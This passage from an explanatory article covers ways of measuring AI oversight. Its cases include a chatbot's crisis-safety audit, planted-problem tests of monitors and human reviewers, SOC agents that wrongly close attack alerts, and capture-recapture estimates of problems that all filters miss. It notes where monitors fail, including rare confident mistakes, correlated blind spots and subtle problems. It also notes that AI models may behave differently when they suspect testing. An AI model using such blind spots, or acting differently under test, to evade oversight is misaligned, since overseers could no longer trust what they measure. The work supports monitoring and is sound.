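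Pinterest uses similar weights to check a model that decides which borderline posts go to human reviewers. Reviewers normally label everything the model sends them, but only an audit sample of what it lets through. In *PINSIEVE*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a new model let through 42% of posts, up from 20% with the old one, while missing slightly fewer bad ones. They cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but could hide the rare, confident mistakes that matter most in oversight.

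They also found that verification bias can damage the filter itself. In a test on past data, they retrained the model in several ways and set it to let through half the posts. It missed 16% of bad posts after retraining on a random selection, but 72% after retraining that concentrated on its known errors.

### A blinded review of 600 conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used random sampling to check the safety systems of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. The researchers looked for conversations in which a user showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm but received no crisis information. An AI judge read 20,000 conversations, and clinicians reviewed those that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not. The review found three failures, all involving self-harm.

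Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six contained signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis information in each. The judge's recall in this sample was 100%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

By the rule of three, failures occur in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the sampled conversations involved a risk at all, so the sample alone can't rule out that Ash fails about half of the users who need crisis information. The wider audit makes a rate that high unlikely, if the judge found most of the cases.

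Clinicians' time limited the audit. Clinicians reviewed every September 2025 conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of four runs, but this produced more false alarms than they could keep up with. For December, they reviewed only those flagged in at least three of the four runs. The September reviews gave some support for this change, because clinicians found no failures in the 318 conversations with only one or two flags.

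Privacy was another limit, because random sampling means reading conversations that no flag has given the company a reason to read. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research, with identifying details removed. These users may differ from the rest, so the failure rate in their conversations may not apply to everyone.

### Planting known problems

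Random sampling takes so much reading because real problems are rare. Staff can read less by planting problems themselves. If they insert 50 transcripts with known problems and the filter flags 40, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. A random sample would need tens of thousands of transcripts for a similarly precise estimate.

That interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the planted problems resemble real ones. Suppose the filter catches 95% of blatant problems and 30% of subtle ones. If every planted problem is blatant, measured recall will be about 95%, however many problems staff plant. If half of the real problems are subtle, true recall is 62.5%. Staff can make planted problems more realistic by copying past incidents, but the filter's developers may already have adjusted it to catch those.

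Planted problems can also test the whole review process. If staff planted 100 problems in the example and these behaved like the real ones, the filter would flag 80, the summaries would mention 60 and reviewers would recognise 45. The company would then know how many problems were lost at each stage. Anthropic's published tests with synthetic attacks cover only the filter.

Other industries already test people this way. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories in the US must process test samples alongside patients' samples without knowing the correct results. Airports also undergo covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a fake weapon through a checkpoint. These test the whole checkpoint, not just the person watching the screen. Similarly, a problem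 planted in the raw log tests both the filter and the reviewers, whereas one planted in the review queue tests only the reviewers.

Both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so Pistillo and colleagues think planted problems probably make detection look better than it is. The tests also need a secret list of the planted problems, so that nobody shuts down a system because of a fake attack.

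### The cost of missing less

A filter that misses fewer problems usually gives people more to read. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured both effects on 1,247 security alerts from a recorded four-day period that included a network attack. They knew 225 of the alerts came from the attack. AI agents investigated each alert and either closed it or sent it to a human analyst.

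Five common agent designs wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3% when at least one did.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to an analyst. It wrongly closed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs. The published scores imply that it sent analysts about 95 more alerts than the most accurate of the five designs and caught 84 more attack alerts, so most of the analysts' extra work was on attack alerts.

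A manager who didn't know the miss rates might have chosen the design that sent analysts only 8.5% of alerts, because it would have looked efficient, even though it missed 54.2% of the attack alerts. AIDA's miss rate may not hold for other attacks, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, and AIDA missed all three alerts from a third kind. On a second recorded attack, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

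### Comparing two filters

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Overseers can do something similar with two filters. Suppose that the first filter finds 80 problems, the second finds 60, and 48 of these are the same. The second filter found 48 of the first one's 80, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all problems, the total is

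80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

Together, the filters found 92 different problems, so about eight remain. To get this estimate, staff have to check both filters' flags but don't have to read transcripts that neither filter flagged.

The calculation assumes that the second filter is no more likely to find a problem the first filter found than one it missed. But filters often find the same problems easy. If both filters had found 56 of the same problems instead of 48, the estimated total would be 86. Together they would have found 84 different problems, so only two would seem to remain when there were actually 16. Correlated filters make the estimate too low, and an overseer could easily mistake their agreement for a sign that they had found everything.

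The security alerts show how strong this correlation can be. Of the 225 attack alerts, 26 escaped all five original designs, compared with about nine expected if the designs had missed alerts independently. All five used the same model, GPT-4.1, which may explain part of the overlap. Applying the two-filter formula to AIDA and the most accurate of the five gives an estimated total of 221 attack alerts, close to the true 225. But it implies that only about one escaped both systems, whereas five did.

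Researchers have adapted related methods to decide when a legal team can stop reading. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tests a cautious rule that uses the estimate's 95% confidence interval instead of the single best estimate. In simulations, it reached about the same recall as earlier methods with less reading. But a confidence interval doesn't account for items that all the filters tend to miss. A company could reduce those misses by pairing filters that work differently, such as a monitor that reads everything and the actions-only monitor suggested earlier.

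### What companies could publish

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. Apollo Research has tested AI monitors by inserting failures into real agent runs. But the researchers say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the monitors' flags. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

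The proposed measure counts only flaws that neither the monitors nor the reviewers identify, so a flaw that a monitor flags and a reviewer then dismisses would count as caught. In the example, a company could report a miss rate of 20% even though its staff failed to notice 55% of the problems. Publishing a separate detection rate for each stage would fix this. Readers would also need to know how many flaws the company planted and how subtle they were, since a company could improve its score by planting obvious ones.

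Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long it takes from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the delay between review and fix was by far the longest. A third measure covers decisions that a company reserves for people, such as approving a large training run. The company would have agents submit deliberately flawed proposals and report what share the staff rejected. A low rate would suggest that people were approving whatever the agents recommended.

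Under this proposal, outside or government assessors would check the figures. They could also design the planted flaws, which would make it harder for a company to choose easy ones. The company could publish the detection rates but would have to keep the flaws secret, because reviewers who had read about them would recognise them in the next test.
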